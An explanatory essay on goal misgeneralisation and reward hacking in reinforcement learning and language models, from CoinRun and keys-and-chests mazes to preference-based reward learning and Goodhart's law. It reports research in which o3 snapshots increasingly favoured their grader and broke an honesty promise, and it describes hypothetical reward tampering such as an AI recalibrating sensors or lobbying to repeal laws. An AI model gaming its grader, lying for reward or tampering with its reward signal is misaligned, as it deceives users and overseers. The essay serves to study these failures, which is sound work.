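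The agent's value function did not match its behavior. The training method used two components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates the value function. The researchers ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the estimate was highest just before the agent passed through, so an agent whose actor matched its critic would have stayed at the wall.

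One correct reward function thus produced two wrong goals in a single agent. This is a problem for predicting a system's behaviour from what it assigns a high value to, because an engineer who examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

CoinRun is small by current standards and is now mainly of historical interest as the clearest demonstration of the problem. Researchers have also used it to test remedies, including ACE, an agent designed around concept extrapolation.

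### When the reward is correct and visible

Someone could object that the CoinRun agent couldn't learn that it was going wrong. It received no reward when it ran past the coin, but its network couldn't take account of that. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that could take account of whether it was rewarded.

An agent moves around a three-dimensional world with obstacles and several coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in an order that changes at random between episodes. It gets a positive reward for visiting the right sphere next and a negative one for visiting a wrong sphere. During training it has a partner, a scripted bot that already knows the order. The agent learns to follow the bot, which is a good way to find the order without the penalties of trial and error.

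The researchers then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the new bot and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe its rewards. The sensible response would have been to follow the bot at first, notice the penalty, and then start to explore.

The reward was correct in both training and the test, and the agent had it as an input throughout. But as long as the partner was reliable, following the partner and visiting the spheres in the right order were the same thing, so the agent had little need to learn what to do when they differed.

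The agent's skill made the outcome worse. By following the anti-expert, it ended with a reward far below zero, while an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. I wouldn't conclude that skilful failure is always worse, since a stuck agent in charge of a ventilator would also be a disaster. But a broken system is usually easier to notice than one that works smoothly towards the wrong goal.

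### More varied training

The obvious remedy is to make training more varied, so that the competing goals separate before deployment. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test, and doing so in more levels helped further.

Shah and colleagues got a similar result with a simple grid game. An agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but they destroy monsters on contact. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around and shields are worth having. In a test of 200 steps, this agent kept collecting shields instead of apples even after most of the monsters were gone. Another agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included time after the monsters were gone,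 and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

In this game, the training data distinguished the two goals, because the agent earned points for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in short episodes, so training did not eliminate the wrong goal. Whether it does depends on how much reward a policy with the wrong goal loses in training.

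An agent may keep following a proxy even when doing so loses it a little reward in training. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each new agent. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

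Suppose the coin is out of place in one of every thousand CoinRun levels. An agent that always runs right, and always misses the displaced coin, averages 9.99 points out of 10. Ordinary training optimizes the average reward, which would rise by only 0.01 points if the agent learned to go for the coin instead.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a different target. The regret of a policy on a level $\ell$ is the difference between the best possible score there and the score that the policy gets:

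$$\text{regret}(\pi,\ell)=\max_{\pi'}J_\ell(\pi',R)-J_\ell(\pi,R)$$

Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose worst regret on any level is as small as possible. In the example, the agent that runs right has a regret of 10 on each level where the coin is displaced, however rare such levels are, while an agent that goes for the coin has a regret of 0 on every level. In practice, a second program searches for levels where the agent's regret is high and adds them to training.

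The paper proves that a policy can come close to the best average score and still misgeneralise its goal, but not if it comes close to the minimax regret. In experiments on computer-generated grid worlds, ordinary training on random levels produced goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were less prone to it, although they didn't always find the minimax policy.

This improves on waiting for rare levels to turn up by chance. But there is no guarantee that the level generator can produce a level where the goals separate, or that the reward function will score that level correctly. CoinRun's levels varied a great deal in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the right, so the goals didn't separate until someone thought of moving it. The police AI's reward function would have scored a heart transplant wrongly even if someone had included one in training.

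### Language models and their graders

Goal misgeneralisation also occurs in language models, sometimes without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a user asks for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, like $x+y-3$, and the computer first asks for the value of each unknown. The model did well with one unknown or three. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?", as if the task included asking at least one question.

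That error is harmless and easy to spot. A harder case involves the process that produces the reward. Developers now train language models extensively on tasks such as programming, where an automated grader scores each answer, often by running tests on the code. If the grader is good, "do what the user wants" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same behaviour. A model that knows enough about its own situation could learn to predict what the grader will reward and aim for that directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call such a model a reward-seeker in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They compare it to a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

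To tell a reward-seeker from a model with the intended goal, researchers need a situation where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. Describing one in the prompt doesn't work well, because the model may not believe it or may recognise a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, treated one such contrast as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. Reading the model's reasoning isn't reliable either, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

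Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what the models treated as fact. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds in which, for example, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A language model turned each description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. They then trained the model under study further on these documents until it treated their contents as true. The documents covered only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

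Most of the preferences were deliberately trivial, such as whether to build a list in a single expression or in a loop, or whether to use single or double quotation marks. Neither question has a right answer, so the only reason for a model to choose one option over the other is that somebody prefers it.

In the first version of the method, the researchers trained test models to please a known party, such as OpenAI's leadership, and then taught them the style preference of just one party. This version failed because the models changed their style by about the same amount whichever party's preference they learned. One model trained to please the leadership learned that European Union law required a certain style, and reasoned that the leadership must support EU law. A model whose only goal is to help users could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

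The solution was to give the parties opposite preferences and to train two copies of each model. In the first copy's world, the grader prefers a certain feature and the other party prefers its absence. In the second copy's world, the preferences are the other way round. If $p_1$ is the share of the first copy's answers that have the feature, and $p_2$ the share of the second copy's, the measure is the difference in log-odds:

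$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive value means the model favors the grader. Log-odds keep changes comparable when a feature is already very common or very rare. On short Python tasks, this version correctly identified which party each of the three test models was trained to please.

The researchers then applied the measure to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law more than earlier ones did. The measure changed comparatively little for contrasts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against the leadership. The model had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just to instructions in general. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

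One experiment used a preference that matters. The model promised a supervisor it would be honest, then faced a task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

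In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership, so the late snapshot lied most often when it believed that its developers wanted honesty and its grader did not.

The 87% is close to the rate at which the late snapshot broke the promise before it was given any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty nearly eliminated the lying. This model's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it predicted would score well.

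Højmark and colleagues also compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained in reward hacking, in this case cheating on tests to raise its score. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the one trained to cheat.

These results cover coding tasks and unreleased snapshots, and the researchers say that a model could be a reward-seeker in one kind of task and not in another. They also can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents favoured one party. The evidence is still strong, because the experiment changes only the model's belief, its behaviour changes accordingly, and the method correctly identifies the goal in models where it is known in advance.

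At least one attempt to find the effect in another model has failed. For a course project described in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. A single small replication can fail for many reasons, including that the model didn't learn what the documents said. But the result is evidence against the idea that any amount of reinforcement learning with automatic grading turns a model into a reward-seeker.

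### Why variety may not help against reward-seeking

Moving the coin during training worked in CoinRun because an agent that always ran right then lost points. No training task can penalise reward-seeking in the same way. The grader's verdict is the reward on every task, so a model that predicts the grader correctly never scores less than a model that does what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues conclude that widening the range of training tasks may not prevent reward-seeking, because training cannot penalise it. Training can penalise only wrong guesses about the grader, and correcting those makes the model a better reward-seeker.

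More varied training could even make the problem worse. *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when reinforcement learning is more diverse. Højmark and colleagues also expect further reinforcement learning to favour reward-seeking, because following the grader scores well in many environments.

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training episodes, split evenly among the kinds of task they cover. With 10 kinds, a habit that helps in only one of them, such as always checking for empty inputs, gets 1,000 episodes of practice. With 1,000 kinds, it gets 10. The habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 10,000 episodes either way, so its advantage over the narrow habits grows with variety, provided that practice in one kind of task carries over to the others.

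In the essay's toy model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate after training, provided that training is diverse enough. The diversity needed, plotted against the starting probability with both scales logarithmic, is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the diversity needed by roughly the same factor.

However, doing what the user wants is also useful in every kind of task. Variety should favour it over narrow habits just as much as it favours reward-seeking, so we can't tell from variety alone which of the two a model will learn. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that involves no unnecessary reasoning about means. I find this inconclusive, since "do what the user asked" seems simple too, and nobody knows which is simpler for a network.

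Grader errors are a better reason to expect reward-seeking. When a grader accepts code that passes the tests but doesn't do the job, a model that aims for the grader's approval gets more reward than one that tries to do the job. In CoinRun, separating the two goals in a small share of levels and rewarding the intended one was enough to change what the agent learned. A grader that is wrong in a small share of tasks also separates the two goals, but it rewards the proxy. Adding variety to the training tasks will produce more of these errors if the new tasks are harder to grade.

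The o3 results fit this account, but they don't test the hypothesis about variety, because they compare early and late stages of one run and so show the effect of *more* training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a way to quantify such effects. Its mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A direct test of the hypothesis would train copies of one model on few and on many kinds of task, using the same amount of compute, and measure how far each follows its grader when the grader conflicts with the intended goal. It would also have to vary how often the grader is wrong. If variety increased reward-seeking only when graders made mistakes, developers could keep widening their training as long as they also improved the grading.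 If it did so even with accurate graders, the variety that helped in CoinRun would contribute to a problem that accurate grading doesn't prevent.

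## When a means is learned as an end

In CoinRun, going right correlated with getting the coin only because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Other proxies correlate with the intended goal because they help achieve it, as a key helps open a door. A terminal goal is wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is wanted because it leads to something else. If a system learns an instrumental goal as a terminal one, it will keep pursuing it even when doing so no longer helps achieve the intended goal.

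### Why value functions break more easily

In reinforcement learning, the reward function should express the terminal goals. The value function covers the instrumental ones, because it gives a state credit for what is likely to follow. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$V^{\pi}(s)=r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^{\pi}(s'\mid s)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

where $P^{\pi}(s'\mid s)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ goes from $s$ to $s'$ next. The value function therefore depends on the reward, on how the world responds to actions, and on how the agent will act later. If either of the last two changes, the value function can become wrong while the reward function stays right.

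Suppose opening a door gives a reward of 1, nothing else gives any reward, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9 per step. Holding the key two steps before the door opens then has a value of $0.9^2=0.81$. If someone moves the door one step further away, the value of the same state falls to 0.729. If the agent's policy changes so that it always drops the key, or someone removes the door, the value falls to 0. The reward rule "1 for opening a door" is correct in all of these cases.

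Now suppose the agent takes the 0.81 as a reward for each key it picks up. Five keys earn 4.05 (ignoring the time between them) and opening one door earns 1, so the agent prefers to collect keys even if the door is still there. It adds up the rewards for all five keys, although the extra keys add no value because one door needs only one.

A reward function can also fail, as the chat assistant's does when clicks no longer indicate happiness. But a value function computed from a reward function has all of that function's faults and can go wrong in other ways too.

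### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues tested a case like this in a maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by touching it, and opens a chest by touching it while holding a key, which uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key could be used to open a chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

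The agent took detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner, and spent the rest of the episode there with chests still unopened. The researchers describe the detours as routine but don't give a rate. They suggest that the agent learned to collect keys and occasionally visit chests.

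This is goal misgeneralisation, since the reward function was correct throughout. The agent may have come to treat keys as an end, or it may have been pursuing chests while overestimating the value of a spare key. Further learning would distinguish these explanations, because experience with useless keys would correct the overestimate. The network did not learn during the test, so the experiment can't show which is right.

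Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the task as a small grid world, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. Agents given ordinary training on random levels collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of those levels had more keys than chests, whereas 2% was enough in CoinRun.

Training on levels where the agent's regret is high helped, except with the most flexible regret-based method, which did worse than ordinary training because it underestimated regret. Calculating regret requires the best possible score on each level, and the practical version of the method estimated this from the best score the agent had reached there. Agents rarely do well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and the agent's regret looked small. When the researchers supplied the exact best scores, the same method avoided the failure even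 at the smallest shares they tested.

### How reward learning picks up means

A programmer wrote the reward in these mazes, but for tasks that are hard to score, developers often learn a reward function from people's choices. The learned function can then reward a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. Her choice is the same either way, but an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

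The standard method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The method then fits a reward function $\hat r$ on the assumption that

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{s\in A}\hat r(s)-\sum_{s\in B}\hat r(s)\Big)$$

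where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. On this assumption, people judge a clip only by the reward within it.

That is implausible for many tasks. Someone who compares two clips of a chess game will usually prefer the one where the opponent loses a queen, although they care only about who wins. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people judge a clip by its reward plus the value they assign to the state where it ends:

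$$\text{score}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t)+V(s_T)$$

If people choose in this way and the learning method assumes the simpler rule, it will learn value as if it were reward. Suppose one clip shows the agent picking up a key and another shows it walking past. Neither clip shows a door opening, so their true rewards are equal, but people prefer the first. The method can fit this preference only by assigning a reward to holding a key. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, comparisons of single steps from a shared starting state yield a reward function equal to the value function plus a constant, if the comparisons link all the states. Longer clips yield a mixture of reward and value.

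Some evidence suggests that people do choose like this. When Christiano and colleagues trained agents on the racing game Enduro, the human judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking a car. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that a model based on regret, which accounts for changes in future value, described people's choices better than one based only on the reward within a clip.

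A third result comes from Christiano and colleagues, who found that in simulated robot tasks, agents trained on a reward function learned from 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggested that the learned function gave positive rewards to any behaviour that high reward typically follows. A program made the comparisons using only the reward within each clip, so nobody's expectations influenced them. This weakens the result as evidence that choices depend on anticipated reward, which is how Marklund and Van Roy interpret it. If the suggested explanation is right, a learned reward function can reward means even when the choices it was trained on reflect only ends.

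The problem also affects inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from how people act. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that this method finds the total value people place on an outcome and treats it as their reward, which loses why they value it. The inferred reward can also reflect people's false beliefs and lack of skill. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), reward learning may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose.

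### How small a mixture is enough

A reward for means is not always harmful. It gives an agent more frequent feedback, and designers often add such rewards by hand to speed up learning. But mixing even a small reward for means into the reward for ends can produce the worst possible behaviour, as Marklund and colleagues showed in an example with three states.

The agent spends most of its time in a waiting state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step and reaches the means, where the reward is $-1$. From there it can either stay indefinitely, with a reward of $-1$ per step, or move on to the end, which gives a large reward $M$ and returns it to the waiting state. The best policy is always to move on from the means to the end.

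Take $M=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them waiting, and earns $100-1=99$, or about 0.97 per step. Now mix the reward with the value function $V_*$ of the best policy:

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta\,V_*$$

Here $\beta$ is the degree of mixing. The table uses $\beta=0.03$ and measures values relative to the waiting state.

| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward |
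|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
| End | 100 | 99.03 | 99.97 |

The means has almost the same value as the end because it is one step away from it. With 3% of that value mixed into the reward, staying at the means earns 1.94 per step, while a full round earns about 1.00 per step because the agent spends so long waiting. An agent that maximises the mixed reward therefore stays at the means forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

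With these numbers, the failure begins at a mixture of just over 2%. With $M=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, it begins at about 0.2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of mixing, however small, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ produce the same failure.

The danger depends heavily on the environment, though. If $M$ is 100 but the agent leaves the waiting state half the time, the mixture has to reach about 58% before the agent prefers to stay at the means. Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment sensitive: the agent can't return often to high-reward states, and it can return often to high-value states whose reward is well below average.

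Some tasks that people care about meet both conditions, because success ends the task. A hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the AI's reward comes from experts' choices between transcripts, it will probably include some reward for each short success. These rewards stop when a cured patient leaves, so the AI may score best by repeating the first exercise indefinitely. Similarly, an agent whose task is to shut itself down could keep collecting rewards for steps towards shutdown and never finish.

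A real case comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports that one agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point out that its learned reward was high while it climbed, which suggests that the reward function had learned the ladder as an end. Their theorem doesn't cover this game, and they expect real learned rewards will rarely be an exact weighted average of reward and value. The proof shows that a slight mixture can be disastrous, but how often that happens in practice is still an empirical question.

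### When the mistake is harmless

The strongest reason to doubt that it happens often is that people's choices may teach something other than value. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that people compare how good the agent's decisions were. In that case the method learns the optimal advantage function, which measures how much an action loses compared with the best action available:

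$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. In the door example, an agent two steps from the door loses nothing by walking on, so the advantage of walking is 0. If it waits for one step, its expected reward falls from 0.81 to $0.9\times0.81=0.729$, so the advantage of waiting is −0.081. A detour to a spare key also has a negative advantage, so an agent rewarded by advantage can never gain by hoarding keys. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage function as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged.

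A learned advantage function contains errors, however, and these can add up. If they make the total around some loop positive, an agent that sums its rewards without discounting will repeat a loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task, even when it should continue. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, using the learned function as a reward changed performance in 75, and this account correctly predicted whether performance improved or worsened in 73 of those.

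An agent can avoid the problem by choosing the action with the highest advantage at each step, without summing advantages over time. Knox and colleagues note that developers trained ChatGPT and similar chat models in roughly this way, scoring each response separately and ignoring later turns. That may explain why reward learning worked so well for chat models despite a poor model of human choice. An agent that adds up learned rewards over a long task doesn't have this protection.

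Marklund and Van Roy propose separating reward from value by fitting a function for each to the same choices. They simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed the robot could leave the grid on one side and re-enter on the other, and so placed a high value on all the corners. The method recovered the same reward function from both people's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated people also chose exactly as the method assumed. Comparing clips that end in the same state made learning faster, because the values then cancel out.

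### When an agent can relearn

A wrong value function may be only a temporary problem, because an agent with a correct reward function can work out the values again. An agent that learns from experience will reach the place where the door used to be, receive nothing, and lower its estimate for that place and then for the steps that lead there. An agent that plans with an accurate world-model can calculate that the key is worth 0 as soon as it learns that the door is gone. This is a good reason to give agents a reward function as well as learned habits, and Knox and colleagues mention that reward functions generalise better when actions start to have different effects.

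The reply holds only if the agent still has a reward to learn from. Many systems, like the agent in the keys-and-chests test, stop learning before deployment, and others operate where nobody measures the reward. Even an agent that sees the reward may not correct its behavior, as when Shah and colleagues' agent kept following the anti-expert despite the penalties.

Relearning also fails if the reward function itself includes people's expectations of later benefit. Suppose a reward model has learned to give a reward of 0.81 for each key. After someone removes the door, the agent updates its value function, which correctly predicts that collecting keys will bring more of this reward. Further learning makes the agent better at collecting keys. Fixing this requires correcting the reward model with new information from people.

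In the Atari experiments, new information did help. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they had stopped updating the reward model with human feedback. Similarly, when Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training in Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, playing extremely long, repetitive rallies.

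Continued feedback works when a person can see that the agent is stuck. Anyone who watches a character stand on a ladder will soon prefer a clip in which it moves on. But the new comparisons can also reflect the person's expectations about what leads to what, so the person may correct one means and teach another. Marklund and colleagues make a similar point about the therapist: its provider could fix the repeated exercise and then find the system pursuing some other instrumental goal. An expert who believes that a useless exercise helps patients would keep approving of it, and the reward model would keep rewarding it.

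## When the agent becomes able to break the correlation

In the experiments described so far, researchers broke the correlation between the proxy and the goal by moving the coin or changing the number of chests. An agent that gains knowledge or power can also break it through its own choices.

### Sensors and laws

Suppose an AI manages an electricity grid, and its reward rises as the average reading from a worldwide network of carbon dioxide sensors falls. At first the AI can lower the readings only by lowering the actual concentration, for example by closing coal plants, so the reward tracks the intended goal. Then the AI finds the software that calibrates the sensors. Years of work on the grid might lower the readings by one part per million, but changing the calibration can lower them by 400 in an afternoon.

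The AI may have had access to this software from the start without knowing what it did. In that case, learning what it does is enough to break the correlation.

The concentration determines the sensor readings, a program turns the readings into a reward, and the AI receives the reward as a number. The AI can break the connection between the concentration and the reward at any of these steps, by surrounding the sensors with clean air, rewriting the program or overwriting the number. Designers therefore have to secure every step.

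*Reward splintering for AI design* gives a subtler example, in which an AI is rewarded for enforcing the law. In training, the law is fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the AI, so the AI can raise its score only by enforcing the law better. If it becomes powerful enough to influence legislation, it can also raise its score by getting rid of laws that are hard to enforce. For example, it could have a city's speed limits abolished so that no driving there counts as speeding.

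Unlike the grid manager, this AI keeps accurate records, and it enforces every law that remains. Tying the reward to the law as it stood in training would not solve the problem, because the AI would go on enforcing laws that parliaments had repealed for good reasons. The designers relied on people deciding what the law is, and they had no reason to specify this while the AI could not affect the law. Armstrong suggests splitting the feature into one that describes the law and one that measures its enforcement. He also suggests that the AI be especially cautious when something that used to be fixed starts to depend on its choices.

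### Reward hacking, tampering and wireheading

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the proxy in ways that do not serve the intended goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies reward tampering, a form of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. The agent might edit the reward function's source code, or corrupt the information the function receives, as the grid manager does. An agent can also hack a reward without tampering, by exploiting the rule as written.

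Wireheading is an older name for tampering in which the agent takes over its own reward signal. The name refers to 1950s experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains through an electrode. The rats kept pressing and neglected to eat and sleep.

According to Everitt and colleagues, the user of a reward function assumes that certain conditions will hold, such as nobody altering the code, and expects the function to match the intended one as long as they do. Tampering breaks those conditions. This is very close to Armstrong's account of splintering, where the unwritten correlations correspond to these conditions.

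According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. A false low reading from the carbon dioxide sensors would have increased the reward from the day the designers connected them. The AI had no incentive to produce one until it became able to, although the reward function stayed the same throughout. The researchers therefore expect tampering to become more common as agents become more capable.

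The argument applies to agents that choose actions for the reward they will bring. Trained networks may not do this. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the only reward in the game. A network that had learned to pursue clean air itself would gain nothing by changing the calibration.

### A widening gap and a broken link

Pushing hard on a proxy can have two effects, and only one of them is a breakdown. Suppose the proxy $P$ and the goal $G$ are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does every weighted sum of them) with a correlation of 0.8. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, the goal score we should expect at a given proxy score is

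$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid P=p]=0.8\,p$$

A proxy score of 2 predicts a goal score of 1.6, and a proxy score of 5 predicts 4. The overestimate grows from 0.4 to 1, but the goal score still rises with the proxy score, so an agent that optimizes the proxy harder still does some good.

This reassuring result depends on the bell curves. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, shows that the highest proxy scores can come almost entirely from error, with no gain in the goal, when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Huge errors are then still rare, but much more common than a bell curve would imply.

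Now take a proxy and a goal that are always equal, both 1 or both −1 with equal probability, except in one situation that occurs once in a million. In that situation the agent has tampered with its reward, and the proxy is 100 while the goal is −100. The average product of the two scores is about $1-0.01=0.99$, and the variance of each is about $1+0.01=1.01$. Their correlation is therefore

$$\frac{0.99}{1.01}\approx0.98$$

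By this measure the second proxy is much better than the first. But an agent that maximises the second proxy will go straight to the tampering state if it can, and get the worst possible result. Correlation weights each situation by how often it occurs, but the agent seeks the highest-scoring situation, however rare it is.

Before the agent can tamper on purpose, its best policy is to aim for the situations that score 1, which serve the goal perfectly. Armstrong's measure of splintering, with weights of 0.5 on the proxy and the goal, is 0 because this policy maximises both. Once the agent can tamper, the best possible scores are 100 on the proxy and 1 on the goal, but the highest weighted average that any single policy can earn is 1. The measure rises to $0.5\times100+0.5\times1-1=49.5$, though neither reward function has changed.

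More data of the same kind would probably not have warned the designers. If they checked 10,000 ordinary situations, there would be a 99% chance that none of them involved tampering, in which case the correlation would appear to be exactly 1.

### Goodhart's law

Economists noticed this problem before computer scientists did. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

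David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, published in 2018. The carbon dioxide sensors can illustrate all of them:

- *Regressional*: the proxy contains some error, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the error. The town with the lowest reading probably has clean air and a sensor that reads a little low.
- *Extremal*: the relationship holds in the usual range and fails outside it. A reading slightly below normal indicates cleaner air, but a reading of zero indicates a broken sensor.
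- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Clean air lowers the reading, but lowering the reading does not clean the air.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with other aims exploits the proxy. A factory owner who knows where the sensors are can release the fumes downwind of them.

The bell curves above are a regressional case, where the proxy becomes less accurate but is still useful. Value splintering mostly involves extremal and causal failures. These variants can also occur together, as when an AI recalibrates the sensors, which exploits a causal gap and produces readings far outside the usual range.

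### A definition based on correlation

Goodhart's law doesn't specify what made the measure good in the first place. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose an answer that begins with a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of acting, such as typical human driving or a language model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. A reward function $\tilde R$ counts as a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a positive correlation $r$ across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

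$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$$

Here $J(\pi,R)$ is the average reward under $\pi$, with later steps counting for less. The condition on correlation excludes reward functions that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The comparison with the base policy excludes results that are only mediocre. Joar Skalse and colleagues had earlier asked when a proxy is unhackable, and found that it essentially had to be a rescaled copy of the true reward.

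The definition applies well to a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The designers want short journeys and use average speed as the proxy. In ordinary traffic, faster cars arrive sooner. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimised the proxy, the autonomous cars blocked the slip roads so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely. Suppose 100 cars were averaging 15 metres per second, and the blockade lets 80 of them move at 25 but leaves 20 standing still. The average speed rises to 20, even though a fifth of the drivers can't finish their journeys.

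Human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely, so the optimised policy had left the situations in which speed was a good proxy. This suggests penalising an agent for doing things that the base policy rarely does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

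where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The quantity $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the old one. If a policy makes some situation $k$ times as common as before, that situation contributes to the average with a weight of $k-1$. The left side is the improvement in true reward, which nobody can observe, and the right side needs only the proxy, the correlation and $\chi^2$. The theorem assumes that the new policy never does anything that has zero probability under the base policy.

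We can apply the bound to the one-in-a-million example, taking the base policy to be one that tampers once in a million steps.

| Policy | $\chi^2$ | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed gain in goal | Actual gain in goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always seek the ordinary score of 1 | 1 | 1.0 | at least 0.81 | 1.0 |
| Always tamper | 1,000,000 | 99.5 | at least −100.5 | −99.5 |

All gains are in standard deviations. The bound guarantees most of the honest policy's improvement, and it allows a severe loss almost exactly as large as the one tampering causes.

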